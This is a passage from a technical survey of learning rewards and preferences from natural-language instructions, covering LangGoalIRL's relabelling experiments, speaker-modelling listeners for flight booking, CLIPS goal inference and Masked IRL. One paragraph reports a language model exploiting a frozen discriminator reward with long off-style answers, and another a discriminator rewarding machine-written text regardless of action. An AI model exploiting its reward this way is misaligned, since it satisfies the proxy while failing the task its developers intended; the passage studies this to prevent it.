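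The networks also use *attention*, which weights the words of the instruction according to where the agent is. Near the end of a hallway, "turn right into the bedroom" can get more weight than the directions the agent has already followed.

### Writing new instructions for old routes

Zhou and Small had only 14,025 training instructions, far fewer than the 130,000 examples that AGILE needed for a much simpler language. They therefore trained another network, the *goal generator*, for the reverse task of writing an instruction for a given route. It adds some randomness to its representation of the route so that it can describe the same route in several ways. Its instructions are fluent but sometimes incomplete. For one route through a bedroom to a bathroom sink, the instruction mentioned the sink but left out the bedroom.

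LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways:

- *Expert relabelling* writes two extra instructions for every demonstrated route.
- *Hindsight relabelling* writes an instruction for a route that the agent has just taken, and gives the pair to the discriminator as a positive example. An agent that was looking for the bedroom and ended up at the pool has failed, but its route is a good example of "walk to the pool".
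- *Hindsight sampling* sets the generated instructions as new tasks for the agent. Its attempts at these produce new routes, and the generator writes instructions for those too.

Zhou and Small tested every combination on new instructions in the training buildings, with eight runs of each.

| Relabelling in use | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.9 |
| Expert relabelling | 45.0 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 42.7 |
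| Hindsight sampling | 39.9 |
| Expert relabelling and hindsight sampling | 44.4 |
| Hindsight relabelling and hindsight sampling | 50.3 |
| Expert relabelling and hindsight relabelling | 50.4 |
| All three | 53.0 |

Every combination that helps includes hindsight relabelling, but using it alone gives worse results than not using it. When it is used alone, the discriminator receives machine-written instructions only with the label 1, because all the negative examples have instructions written by people. The easiest way to tell the two groups apart is by who wrote the instruction. Zhou and Small observed the discriminator doing this, giving high rewards to generated instructions whatever action the agent took.

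Expert relabelling and hindsight sampling both repair the fault by giving the agent generated instructions to attempt. Those attempts become negative examples, so machine-written text appears under both labels and no longer reveals which label is correct. Hindsight sampling alone fails for a different reason, which is that the reward model has had no positive examples of the new instructions the agent practises on, so it scores the attempts badly.

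The drop from 44.9% to 42.7% is small and would be weak evidence for the explanation on its own, but a further test produced a much larger effect. In *hindsight experience replay*, the policy trains on its own old routes as though someone had asked for them, using generated instructions. This gave 46.4% alone, but 10.1% when combined with hindsight relabelling and neither of the other steps. The policy was training on the very instructions that the discriminator had learned to reward unconditionally.

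### Results in new buildings

With all three kinds of relabelling, LangGoalIRL succeeded 53.0% of the time in the training buildings and 35.7% of the time in buildings it had never entered. Behaviour cloning succeeded 44.5% and 30.0% of the time, and the adversarial method without relabelling succeeded 44.9% and 30.8% of the time. Nearly all of the gain over cloning therefore came from the extra instructions and how the method used them, and the learned reward added little by itself, at least within a budget of one million steps.

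The later rise to 49.1%, after practice in the new buildings, depended on how the practice routes were chosen. Zhou and Small trained a policy that takes no instruction and moves as the demonstrators tend to move. They used it to produce 15,000 routes through the new buildings, had the generator describe them, and used the routes and descriptions as demonstrations. With routes from random wandering instead, the success rate after practice was 34.7%, slightly below the 35.7% before practice. With only 5,000 routes from the policy that imitates people, it was 45.2%. So most of the benefit came from knowing how people usually move through buildings.

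Tan, Yu and Bansal's 2019 navigation system reached 62.1% in the training buildings and 64.5% in new ones. Zhou and Small treat these figures as an upper bound because the system trained with extra information: the best action at every point, and instructions for every shortest path in the training buildings. They say that without this information, the system is the same as their cloning baseline. This gives a team with a complete map of its training buildings a reason to use the map instead of learning a reward.

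### The same methods in different papers

Since later papers used earlier methods as baselines, the same methods have results in several places.

| Method (success rate, %) | Blocks on a grid | Simulated houses: familiar | Simulated houses: new | Scanned buildings: familiar | Scanned buildings: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE | 99.5 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| Adversarial method, exact planning | – | 49.8 | 28.3 | – | – |
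| Fu and colleagues' reward, exact planning | – | 51.9 | 36.4 | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues' reward, trial and error | – | – | – | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 19.6 | 8.5 | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| LangGoalIRL | – | – | – | 53.0 | 35.7 |

AGILE's performance dropped from nearly perfect to worse than cloning in the scanned buildings. Fu and colleagues' reward easily beat cloning in the houses they used but lost to it in the buildings Zhou and Small used. In each case, researchers proposing a competing method ran the baseline and had less reason to tune it than their own system. Still, the drops are too large for tuning to be the obvious explanation, and the papers contain enough detail to suggest others.

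One change is the move from exact planning to trial and error. In Fu and colleagues' houses, AGILE learned by trial and error and solved no pick-and-place tasks, even in training, where it solved 40.9% of the navigation tasks. Fu and colleagues' adversarial baseline with exact planning did far better, but it also used a different discriminator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. Their own reward also lost most of its benefit without the exact planner. Zhou and Small's version of Fu and colleagues' method keeps the reward network but trains it adversarially, so its 21.6% in new buildings is weak evidence about the exact method.

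The amount of practice differs even more. AGILE had 500 million steps on a grid of 25 tiles, while every method in the scanned buildings had one million. An agent that starts by moving at random rarely stops at the right place in a large building, and AGILE's reward is 0 almost everywhere once the discriminator has become strict. Zhou and Small give this sparse, all-or-nothing reward as one likely reason for AGILE's result. Discarding too many examples may also have hurt. Fu and colleagues kept the setting that had worked on the grid, which uses 25% of the examples and discards the other 75%. Where an agent hardly ever succeeds, nearly all the discarded examples are real failures, and they are the most instructive ones.

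The language also got harder. AGILE's relation formulas use 12 symbols, and at its best it had about 130 examples for each instruction. The directions in Room-2-Room use 991 different words, and almost every instruction is new. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from a comparison of two methods. Zhou and Small's version of Fu and colleagues' network combines a state with a summary of the whole instruction. Zhou and Small's own basic method differs only in adding attention over the words, which raised the success rate from 35.9% to 44.9% in familiar buildings and from 21.6% to 30.8% in new ones. A single summary can be enough for a five-word command, but it apparently loses too much of the detail in 29-word directions.

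None of these experiments varied the language while keeping the practice and the buildings the same, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the drop. A fair test would give AGILE human directions on its own grid, or use template commands in the scanned buildings.

### What came afterwards

Newer systems score much higher on Room-2-Room. *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports success rates of 81% in familiar buildings and 77% in new ones, against LangGoalIRL's 53.0% and 35.7%. Its system tracks which parts of the instruction the agent has already carried out, a more developed version of what attention did in Zhou and Small's model.

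Later work has kept the goal generator more than the learned reward. In *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (2024), a navigator and an instruction generator improve each other over repeated rounds. The navigator beat the human score of 76% on Room-2-Room, on a measure that combines success with route length. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) puts the strongest trained systems at about 66% to 70% on a harder version, in which the agent moves freely instead of jumping between fixed points. Its own system matches them using pretrained models and no robot data. Pretrained models that already understand directions reduce the need to learn the language from a few thousand routes.

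Discriminators that take an instruction are in use again in robot manipulation. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, began with π0.5, a large robot model trained by cloning, and argued that cloning gives a robot only examples of correct behavior. They trained two discriminators on the existing demonstrations. One distinguishes the expert's actions from the policy's, as in Ho and Ermon's method. The other learns from demonstrations paired with wrong instructions, much as in Żołna and colleagues' method, and from correct instructions paired with wrong actions. The reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of their outputs, and the policy trains on it using only recorded data.

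Kondoh and colleagues chose wrong instructions that were moderately similar to the correct one, because a completely different instruction is too easy to reject and a very similar one may describe the same movement. When they replaced both the instruction and the action, the new pair could happen to match, so they treated these pairs as unlabelled instead of negative.

Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 27% to 41% when objects were in new positions, and from 25% to 41% when the task changed. When only the wording changed, π0.5 already succeeded about 95% of the time and the gain was small. Without any relabelling, the method reached 38% with moved objects and 31% with changed tasks. Most of the improvement on moved objects therefore came from the adversarial reward and the reinforcement learning, but relabelling accounted for more than half of the improvement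 on changed tasks, where the robot has to attend to the words. The method also beat π0.5 on all four tasks with a real robot, for example raising the success rate at putting clothes in a basket from 80% to 93%, but each task had only ten trials.

Developers of language models have used the same idea, with expert answers in place of demonstrations. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) both train a judge and a language model together, without a program that checks whether answers are correct. This can lead to a problem similar to the one with hindsight relabelling. If every expert answer is a positive example and every answer from the model a negative one, the judge can learn to tell them apart by writing style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by counting the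 model's answers as positive when they agree with the expert's, and by adding expert answers with deliberate errors to the negatives, so that each label covers text from both sources.

Training the reward model alongside the learner also makes the reward model harder to exploit. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that learns to imitate another model's answers, with a discriminator as its reward model. When the developers froze the discriminator, the learner began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (pieces of words) that were far from the style it was supposed to copy. Training the two together kept the learner stable for thousands of steps. Bahdanau and colleagues' agent did improve with a frozen reward model when the red squares stopped moving, but its grid of 25 tiles left little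 room for exploiting the reward.

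## Inferring preferences from how people phrase a request

A reward model trained on instructions and examples learns which outcomes satisfy an instruction. It does not model why the person phrased the request as they did, although the phrasing can reveal preferences that also apply to later tasks. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when the JetBlue flight is an expensive one. An assistant that considered only the chosen flight would guess that the user likes both JetBlue and high prices. But the user said "the JetBlue flight" and not "the expensive flight", so they probably cared about the airline and may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal, which matters when the assistant has to book the next trip on its own.

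### A listener that models the speaker

Lin and colleagues build on the Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science in which a listener works out what speakers mean by asking why they chose those words over others. Let θ be the user's preferences, written as one weight for each feature of a flight. Let u be the utterance, meaning whatever the user says, and let M be the set of flights on offer. The listener applies Bayes' rule over candidate rewards:

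p(θ | u, M) ∝ p_speaker(u | θ, M) · p(θ | M)

The speaker is a mixture of two kinds of speaker:

p_speaker(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

- p_action is the probability of the utterance if the speaker only wants the assistant to pick the right flight now.
- p_reward is its probability if the speaker is describing general preferences, whatever flights are on offer.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness. At α = 1 the words only point to a flight, and at α = 0 they only describe preferences.

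The first kind of speaker has a flight in mind and then finds words for it:

p_action(u | θ, M) = Σ p_refer(u | ξ, M) · p_opt(ξ | θ, M), summed over the flights ξ

Here p_opt is the probability that a user with preferences θ wants flight ξ. It has the usual exponential form, but Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, so the user always wants the best flight under θ. The other factor, p_refer, is higher for words that would lead an ordinary instruction-follower to pick that flight.

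Invented numbers show what the mixture does. Suppose the JetBlue flight is the most expensive of three, and the user cares about only one thing, which may be JetBlue, high prices or low prices. (A taste for high prices is odd, but some users in the experiment had one.) The user can say "the JetBlue flight", "the most expensive flight" or "the cheapest flight". The first two pick out the same flight, so a user who wants it and is only pointing says each half of the time. Suppose also that a user who is describing a preference names the right one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The probabilities of saying "the JetBlue flight" are then:

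| What the user likes | Pointing to a flight | Describing a preference | Mixture with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| High prices | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Low prices | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Each column adds up to 1, so if the three users were equally likely at first, each column also gives the probabilities the listener assigns to them after the request. Pointing cannot distinguish the first two users. Describing distinguishes them but leaves a preference for low prices as likely as one for high prices, although nobody who cared only about low prices would want the most expensive flight. The mixture uses both pieces of evidence.

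Two language networks supply the probabilities. One learns which flight an utterance refers to, and the other learns which utterances go with which preferences. The second is harder to train because many utterances only identify a flight, so training estimates how likely each one is to describe preferences and gives more weight to the likelier ones. The model turns scores into probabilities by comparing the utterance with a fixed list of short sentences from the training data.

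### The flight-booking experiment

Lin and colleagues collected their data from a game between pairs of online workers. One worker played a customer with eight hidden weights on features such as airline and price, each set at random to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The customer saw three flights and described the best one. The other worker, playing the assistant, then saw more sets of three flights for the same customer. In each round, the assistant could guess, gaining 25 points if right and losing 100 if wrong, or give up 20 points for another description. Customers therefore benefited from giving descriptions that would also help in later rounds. The workers wrote 2,568 utterances in 813 games, and Lin and colleagues kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing.

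After each utterance, the model used its estimated weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. Its score is how often it chose the flight that the customer's true weights ranked highest.

| Method | Accuracy on new choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33.3 |
| Actions only (α = 1) | 52.8 |
| Descriptions only (α = 0) | 57.8 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1 |
| Knowing three of the eight weights exactly | 60.2 |
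| Oracle that switches between actions and descriptions | 62.9 |

The actions-only model represents the approach of MacGlashan et al. and Fu et al., who inferred rewards from behaviour. Adding descriptions to it gained 6.3 points, while adding actions to the descriptions-only model gained 1.3, a small but statistically significant improvement. The test games probably favour descriptions somewhat, because they come from the pairs who did best in a game that rewarded general statements.

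Modelling the speaker mattered more than adding the actions. Versions that inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely a speaker was to choose those words, did 5 to 6 points worse than the full model.

Descriptions help most at the start. Users tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, so one sentence can determine the most important weights, while a single chosen flight is consistent with many different preferences. But users mention the same features again in later rounds, whereas each new choice of flight gives some evidence about all eight features. The full model's advantage over descriptions alone therefore grew as the game went on.

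The descriptions-only model did best on sentences like "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american", while the actions-only model did best on short ones such as "the cheaper the better". The oracle uses whichever model is more accurate in each round. No real assistant could do this, because it requires knowing the true preferences, but the oracle's 62.9% accuracy shows that a fixed α of 0.5 loses accuracy. A real assistant would have to judge from the sentence itself which model to rely on. When someone asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight", "JetBlue" may be a lasting preference or just the easiest way to identify that flight.

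Mistakes about which flight the user meant also reduce accuracy. The network that identifies the flight was right 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds it got wrong, the full model's lead over descriptions alone after six utterances grew from 2 points to 6. A booking site could get the same benefit by letting the user click on the flight.

The model's main restriction is its list of eight features. A customer who cared about legroom, which is not on the list, would mislead the listener, just as a missing preference misled the robot with the coffee mug. The workers were also acting out random preferences, so the listener could not use the fact that most people like cheap flights.

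### Instructions and descriptions

In Lin and colleagues' model, α sets the balance between pointing and describing, but the model doesn't explain why one speaker points and another describes. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) derives the balance from what the speaker is trying to achieve. In its task, a guide helps tourists pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its colour value (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its pattern value (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description, such as "green is worth +2".

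The guide sees only the first patch that the tourist will visit. If the tourist will visit H patches in total, the most helpful utterance is the one with the highest

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the tourist's expected reward in the visible patch, and U_future is the average over all the patches that might follow. 1/H has much the same role as α. With one patch, only the present counts, and with four patches, the future has three quarters of the weight.

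Each patch has three of the nine kinds of mushroom. A tourist told to take the spotted green one earns 3 when it is there, which is a third of the time, and otherwise picks at random from mushrooms worth slightly less than zero on average. The tourist therefore averages 0.75 per patch, compared with 1.75 for one who always takes the best mushroom. A description of what green mushrooms are worth applies in every patch that has one, and also gives the tourist some information about the patches that don't. In simulations, instructions were best for a single patch and descriptions were best for longer trips.

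Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 participants, who produced 2,772 utterances for tourists visiting one, two or four patches. As predicted, participants favoured instructions for one patch and descriptions for two or four. The researchers then compared a literal listener, which takes each utterance at face value, with pragmatic listeners, which work backwards from the speaker model to infer the values of the features. The literal listener earned 0.79 per future patch. A pragmatic listener that assumed H = 1 earned 0.83, and one that assumed H = 4 earned 0.91. One that inferred the horizon from the utterance, treating an instruction as a sign of a short trip and a description as a sign of a long one, earned 0.94, slightly more than a listener that knew the true horizon (0.93). Inferring the horizon is one answer to the problem of the fixed α, but this experiment tested an easy version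 of the problem, because participants chose their utterances from menus and so never mixed instruction and description in one sentence.

The average gain of 0.15 over the literal listener came entirely from the instructions. On the 1,203 instructions, pragmatic reasoning gained 0.42 because it used requests like "take this one" to infer what makes a mushroom good. On the 1,569 descriptions, it lost 0.07. The speaker model assumes that people say whatever produces the best choices, true or not, so it predicts that a guide will exaggerate, for example by saying "spotted is worth +2" when the true value is +1. The participants nearly always told the truth and said +1, and the listener then gave too much probability to other values. A more accurate speaker model would include a preference for the truth. Without that preference, a listener does better by taking plain descriptions literally.

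The features a speaker leaves out can also be evidence of their preferences. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask users which of two examples they prefer and which features decided it, and treat every other feature as irrelevant. Suppose a user prefers a mushroom with poison level 0 and weight 1 to one with poison level 10 and weight 2, and mentions only the poison. The method adds a training example with the weights swapped and the same preference. On the mushroom task and the flight task, this method learned better rewards than learning from comparisons alone. The inference fails when people omit something because it is obvious. A traveller who never mentions price may well expect the assistant to avoid expensive flights anyway.

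### Words and actions during a task

Lin's users and Sumers's guides only talk, but people often ask for help halfway through a task. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, studied a grid of rooms where a person wants one of four coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. A robot can fetch keys and use them to open doors of the same colour, but it may not pick up gems. An observer watches the person and the robot and has to infer which gem the person wants.

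For each gem g, the model works out a joint plan π for the person and the robot. It then asks how well this plan explains what the observer has heard and seen:

P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π) · Π P(person's action | π) · P(robot's action | π), multiplied over the steps so far

P(g) gives the four gems equal probability. To get P(u | π), the model extracts the steps in the plan where the robot helps, such as unlocking a door, and uses a version of GPT-3 to calculate how likely someone is to describe those steps in the words of the request. Action probabilities follow the usual exponential rule.

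In one case the person says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The green gem is in the open, so someone who wanted it would not need to ask. The red gem is nearer to the red door, so someone who wanted it would have asked for the red door. The model therefore rates the yellow and blue gems as more likely goals before anyone has moved, as the human observers did.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 scenarios to 120 participants, half of whom did not get the instruction. The model's probabilities correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.96 with the instruction and 0.93 without it. At the start, the model gave the true goal a probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 (chance) without it. Halfway through, the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.55, and by the end they were 0.99 and 0.98. The instruction made the inference faster but barely changed the final answer. The speed is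 useful to a helper, which has to act before the task is finished.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a method in which the robot itself is the observer. A robot that has stood still might treat its own stillness as part of the person's plan and conclude that the person wants a gem they can get without help. CLIPS therefore removes the factor for the robot's own actions from the formula and counts only what the person says and does. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. If the person asks for "the red door" and there are two, it can open the one that leads to two likely gems instead of the one that leads to a single gem.

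The tests of CLIPS used 30 problems in the grid and 25 in a simulated household. In one household problem, a person lays three plates and then asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Grid | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
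| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, shown the final picture and the request | 0.29 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | – |

Joint plans in the grid were 26% to 68% longer with the baseline methods than with CLIPS. Combining words and actions clearly helps, though the researchers wrote problems in which the words or the actions were ambiguous, and they simulated the person being helped. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its poor result doesn't show what later models can do.

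CLIPS considers every possible goal and plan, which are few in both settings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach breaks down as the number grows. CLIPS also assumes that the person is roughly rational. The earlier model sometimes went wrong when someone stood idle for a few extra steps, and Ying and colleagues note that real speakers may forget to mention a step or have a suboptimal plan in mind. CLIPS partly accounts for this by treating the person's reliability, β, as unknown and estimating it along with the goal.

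### Inferring the intention before acting

In *Infer Human’s Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the explicit speaker model with a trained network but still infer what the person wants in a separate step. They use HandMeThat, a text-based household benchmark in which a person works on a task for a while, then stops and asks the robot for something, for example "Could you pass that from the sofa?" If the person has been putting books into a box, "that" is probably a book.

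The benchmark has four levels. At level 1 the request is clear and the robot only has to plan. At level 2 it must also use what the person has done so far. Level 3 adds reasoning about the choice of words. For example, a room might have books all over it and a single coat, which is on the sofa, and either a book or the coat would help the person. Asking for something "from the sofa" then suggests a book, since someone who wanted the coat could just have asked for the coat. At level 4 the available information is not enough to determine the answer, and the robot has to rely on what people usually want.

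Wan and colleagues compared networks that map a request directly to actions with networks that first predict the specific task the person has in mind. Another version begins by predicting which part of the person's overall plan the request belongs to. They trained small networks of about 5 million parameters from scratch and also prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from 2023, to follow the same steps.

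| Method (success rate, %) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with hints about the task | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Small network, straight to actions | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Small network, intention first | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Small network, plan, then intention | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |

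Inferring the intention first helped the small network at every level, for an average of 64.5%, and it helped GPT-4 Turbo at every level where the request was ambiguous. Also predicting the person's plan helped the small network only at level 4, and hurt it at level 1, where there was no hidden intention to find.

The small network beat people by 21 points at level 4, where by design the information does not determine the answer, but this comparison needs care. The network trained on thousands of cases from the program that also generated the test cases, each labeled with the true intention, so it could learn which goals that program tends to produce. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes failed because it had not learned those goals. For example, it handed a radish to someone making soup, which is sensible, but no soup in the benchmark's list of goals contains radish. The results are good evidence for a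 separate intention step, but much weaker evidence that the network can infer what people want outside this benchmark.

### When nobody can list the goals

Some later work removes the fixed list. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) represents goals as ordinary sentences. The system prompts a language model to play a person with a particular goal, then measures how probable the user's actual words are for someone in that role. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles, and nobody has to define a feature for sweetness.

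Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, also let the list of candidate goals change during the conversation. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which better fits the conversation. The share of comparisons a set wins estimates how likely it is. Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping, household tasks and coding, and report that it matched what users wanted more closely than agents that did not track goals. The users were simulated, and a language model judged most of the results, with human raters as a check. The method lacks the guarantee that comes with exact calculation, and Ma and colleagues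 do not claim it is optimal.

A fixed list of alternative sentences isn't necessary either. *PragReST* (2026) trains a language model to generate other things the speaker could plausibly have said and compare them with the actual words before interpreting what the speaker said.

All of these systems depend on how well a language model weighs evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a simplified version of the flight task with four features and 624 possible users. The assistant saw only which flights the user chose, not any descriptions. After five rounds, exact Bayesian updating picked the user's flight from new sets of three 81% of the time. Eight language models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached between 37% and 58%, and most had barely improved since the first round. According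 to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the exact calculation, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. Their scores rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training them on the correct answers instead gave only 53–62%, apparently because always seeing the right choice doesn't teach a model how to be uncertain. The improvement carried over to shopping for real products on the web, where an exact Bayesian model would be very difficult to write down. So training in a small world with a short list of features can prepare a model for larger ones, at least when the evidence consists of choices.

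The assumption that the partner is cooperative and roughly rational has changed least. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes that earlier tests of speaker and listener models were untimed, turn-based or limited to a single reference, and that newer speaker models, which plan around a listener whose beliefs change, have been tested only with simulated listeners. Unlike a simulated listener, which always fills in what the speaker left unsaid, a real one may wonder whether the speaker forgot to mention it.

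## Using demonstrations and questions to settle vague instructions

Someone who tells a robot only "Stay away" may think the rest is obvious or may have forgotten to say it. The robot can look for the missing information in a demonstration, or it can ask. Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues built for the robot arm with the coffee mug, relies on the demonstration.

### Completing the command

Before any reward learning starts, the language model GPT-5 receives four things:

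- a description of the scene, which contains a table, a laptop and a person;
- the command, "Stay away";
- the demonstration, as 19 numbers for each of 21 moments;
- the shortest path between the same start and end points, in the same format.

For someone with no preferences, the arm would take roughly the shortest path. If the demonstration passes much farther from the laptop than the shortest path does, but no farther from the person or the table, the detour suggests that the speaker meant the laptop. GPT-5 then returns "Stay away from the laptop". It must keep the original wording and may use each object only once.

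If the demonstrated path stays far from both the laptop and the person, GPT-5 returns a command for each, and both commands go into the training data with the same demonstration. The method therefore leaves the ambiguity unresolved when the path makes the readings equally likely.

### Marking what matters

Another language model, GPT-4o, then reads the completed command and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The numbers are the gripper's position (3) and rotation (9), the positions of the person (3) and the laptop (3), and the height of the table (1). For "Stay away from the laptop", only the six numbers for the positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant.

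These marks address a weakness of plain language conditioning, in which the reward network receives the command and all 19 numbers and must learn which ones matter. With few demonstrations, it can learn coincidental patterns. For example, if the gripper was slightly rotated whenever it passed the laptop, the network could learn to reward the rotation.

Masked IRL discourages this with a penalty. For each irrelevant number, training adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to that number alone, calculates the reward again, and penalises any change:

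L_mask(θ) = average over demonstrations of Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)|, where the sum runs over the states s in each demonstration and the numbers j.

Here mⱼ is the mark for number j, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with that number changed. The factor (1 − mⱼ) removes the penalty for relevant numbers. The full objective to minimise is

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ · L_mask(θ).

L_IRL is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, with Z estimated from sampled trajectories. Hwang and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

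A simpler method would set the irrelevant numbers to zero. This works if the marks are right, but a wrong mark removes information the reward depends on. If GPT-4o marks the laptop's position as irrelevant to a command about the laptop, the network does not receive that position, and more demonstrations of that command will not help.

With the penalty, the demonstrations can override a wrong mark. Suppose using the laptop's position lowers L_IRL by 2 and raises L_mask by 0.1. With λ = 10, the penalty adds 1, so the objective falls by 1 and training keeps the dependence. If using a coincidental rotation lowers L_IRL by only 0.3 for the same penalty, training removes that dependence.

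The experiments fit this explanation. Deletion and the penalty both beat plain conditioning when the marks were correct. With GPT-4o's marks, the penalty still beat plain conditioning, but deletion performed poorly, especially with many demonstrations.

### How well Masked IRL worked

Hwang and colleagues first tested the method in simulation with clear commands. Each simulated user had one of the 242 possible preferences. They trained the reward model on 40 of these preferences, then briefly on 30 new ones. They measured the *win rate*, which is how often the model gave the higher reward to whichever of two unseen trajectories had the higher true reward for the user. Plain conditioning needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to reach a comparable win rate, and deletion needed up to 33% more.

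A script then made the commands vague by removing either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The commands covered only six preferences, which were to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. GPT-5 clarified the commands correctly 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. A blind guess would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half of the time when the relation is missing, so the demonstration clearly helped. An answer counted as right if any command GPT-5 returned was correct, but this made little difference because it returned only 1.12 commands on average.

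The clarified commands also led to better marks:

| Command given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked. Given only "Stay away", GPT-4o marked too many numbers, and clarification removed many of the false marks. Recall fell slightly, probably because a wrong clarification can lead GPT-4o to mark numbers for the wrong object.

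On preferences that were not in the training data, Masked IRL with clarified commands had a 21.4% higher win rate than plain conditioning with vague ones. This figure combines the effects of the clarification and the penalty. It also favors the method, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five clarification rounds, which nobody could identify without knowing the right answers. The models trained on clarified commands also received clarified commands in the test. Without clarification, "Stay away" could mean any of three preferences, and no amount of training would let a model determine which. But clarification also improved the win rates of plain conditioning and deletion on these preferences, so it helps somewhat even without the penalty.

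For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, covering 50 preferences and 12 arrangements of objects. The researchers measured *regret*, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory in the test set and the one the learned reward picks. Compared with plain conditioning, Masked IRL had 59.4% lower regret with correct marks and 44.8% lower regret with GPT-4o's marks. Regret is better evidence than the win rate because a robot has to choose a path, not just compare two. Masked IRL's reward also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, though the penalty trains it to do that.

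### Preferences that nobody mentions

The penalty can also train the reward to ignore preferences the user left unstated. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" probably also wants the mug to stay upright. If GPT-4o goes only by the command, it will mark the gripper's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty will train the reward to ignore whether the mug is tipping over. The experiments with clear commands could not reveal this problem because each command covered the features in the simulated user's reward. In the terms used for the block-building robot, Masked IRL resolves ambiguity but can make under-specification worse.

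Demonstrations can also leave a person's preferences unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright while showing a robot how to carry coffee. The arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell from the recordings whether the person doesn't care how close the arm comes to the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

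Their model of the demonstrator shows why. It gives each feature its own level of attention:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)), summed over the features i.

φᵢ(τ) is the feature's total along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it while demonstrating. The data depend only on the product βᵢθᵢ. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ fits equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

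### How the robot finds out what to ask

Merker and colleagues call their method Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It relies on the fact that people who attend to a feature keep it fairly constant. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations.
2. Compare each variance with simulated demonstrators, some of whom attended to that feature and some of whom ignored it. A raw variance means little alone, because distances and angles have different scales.
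3. Use Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features.
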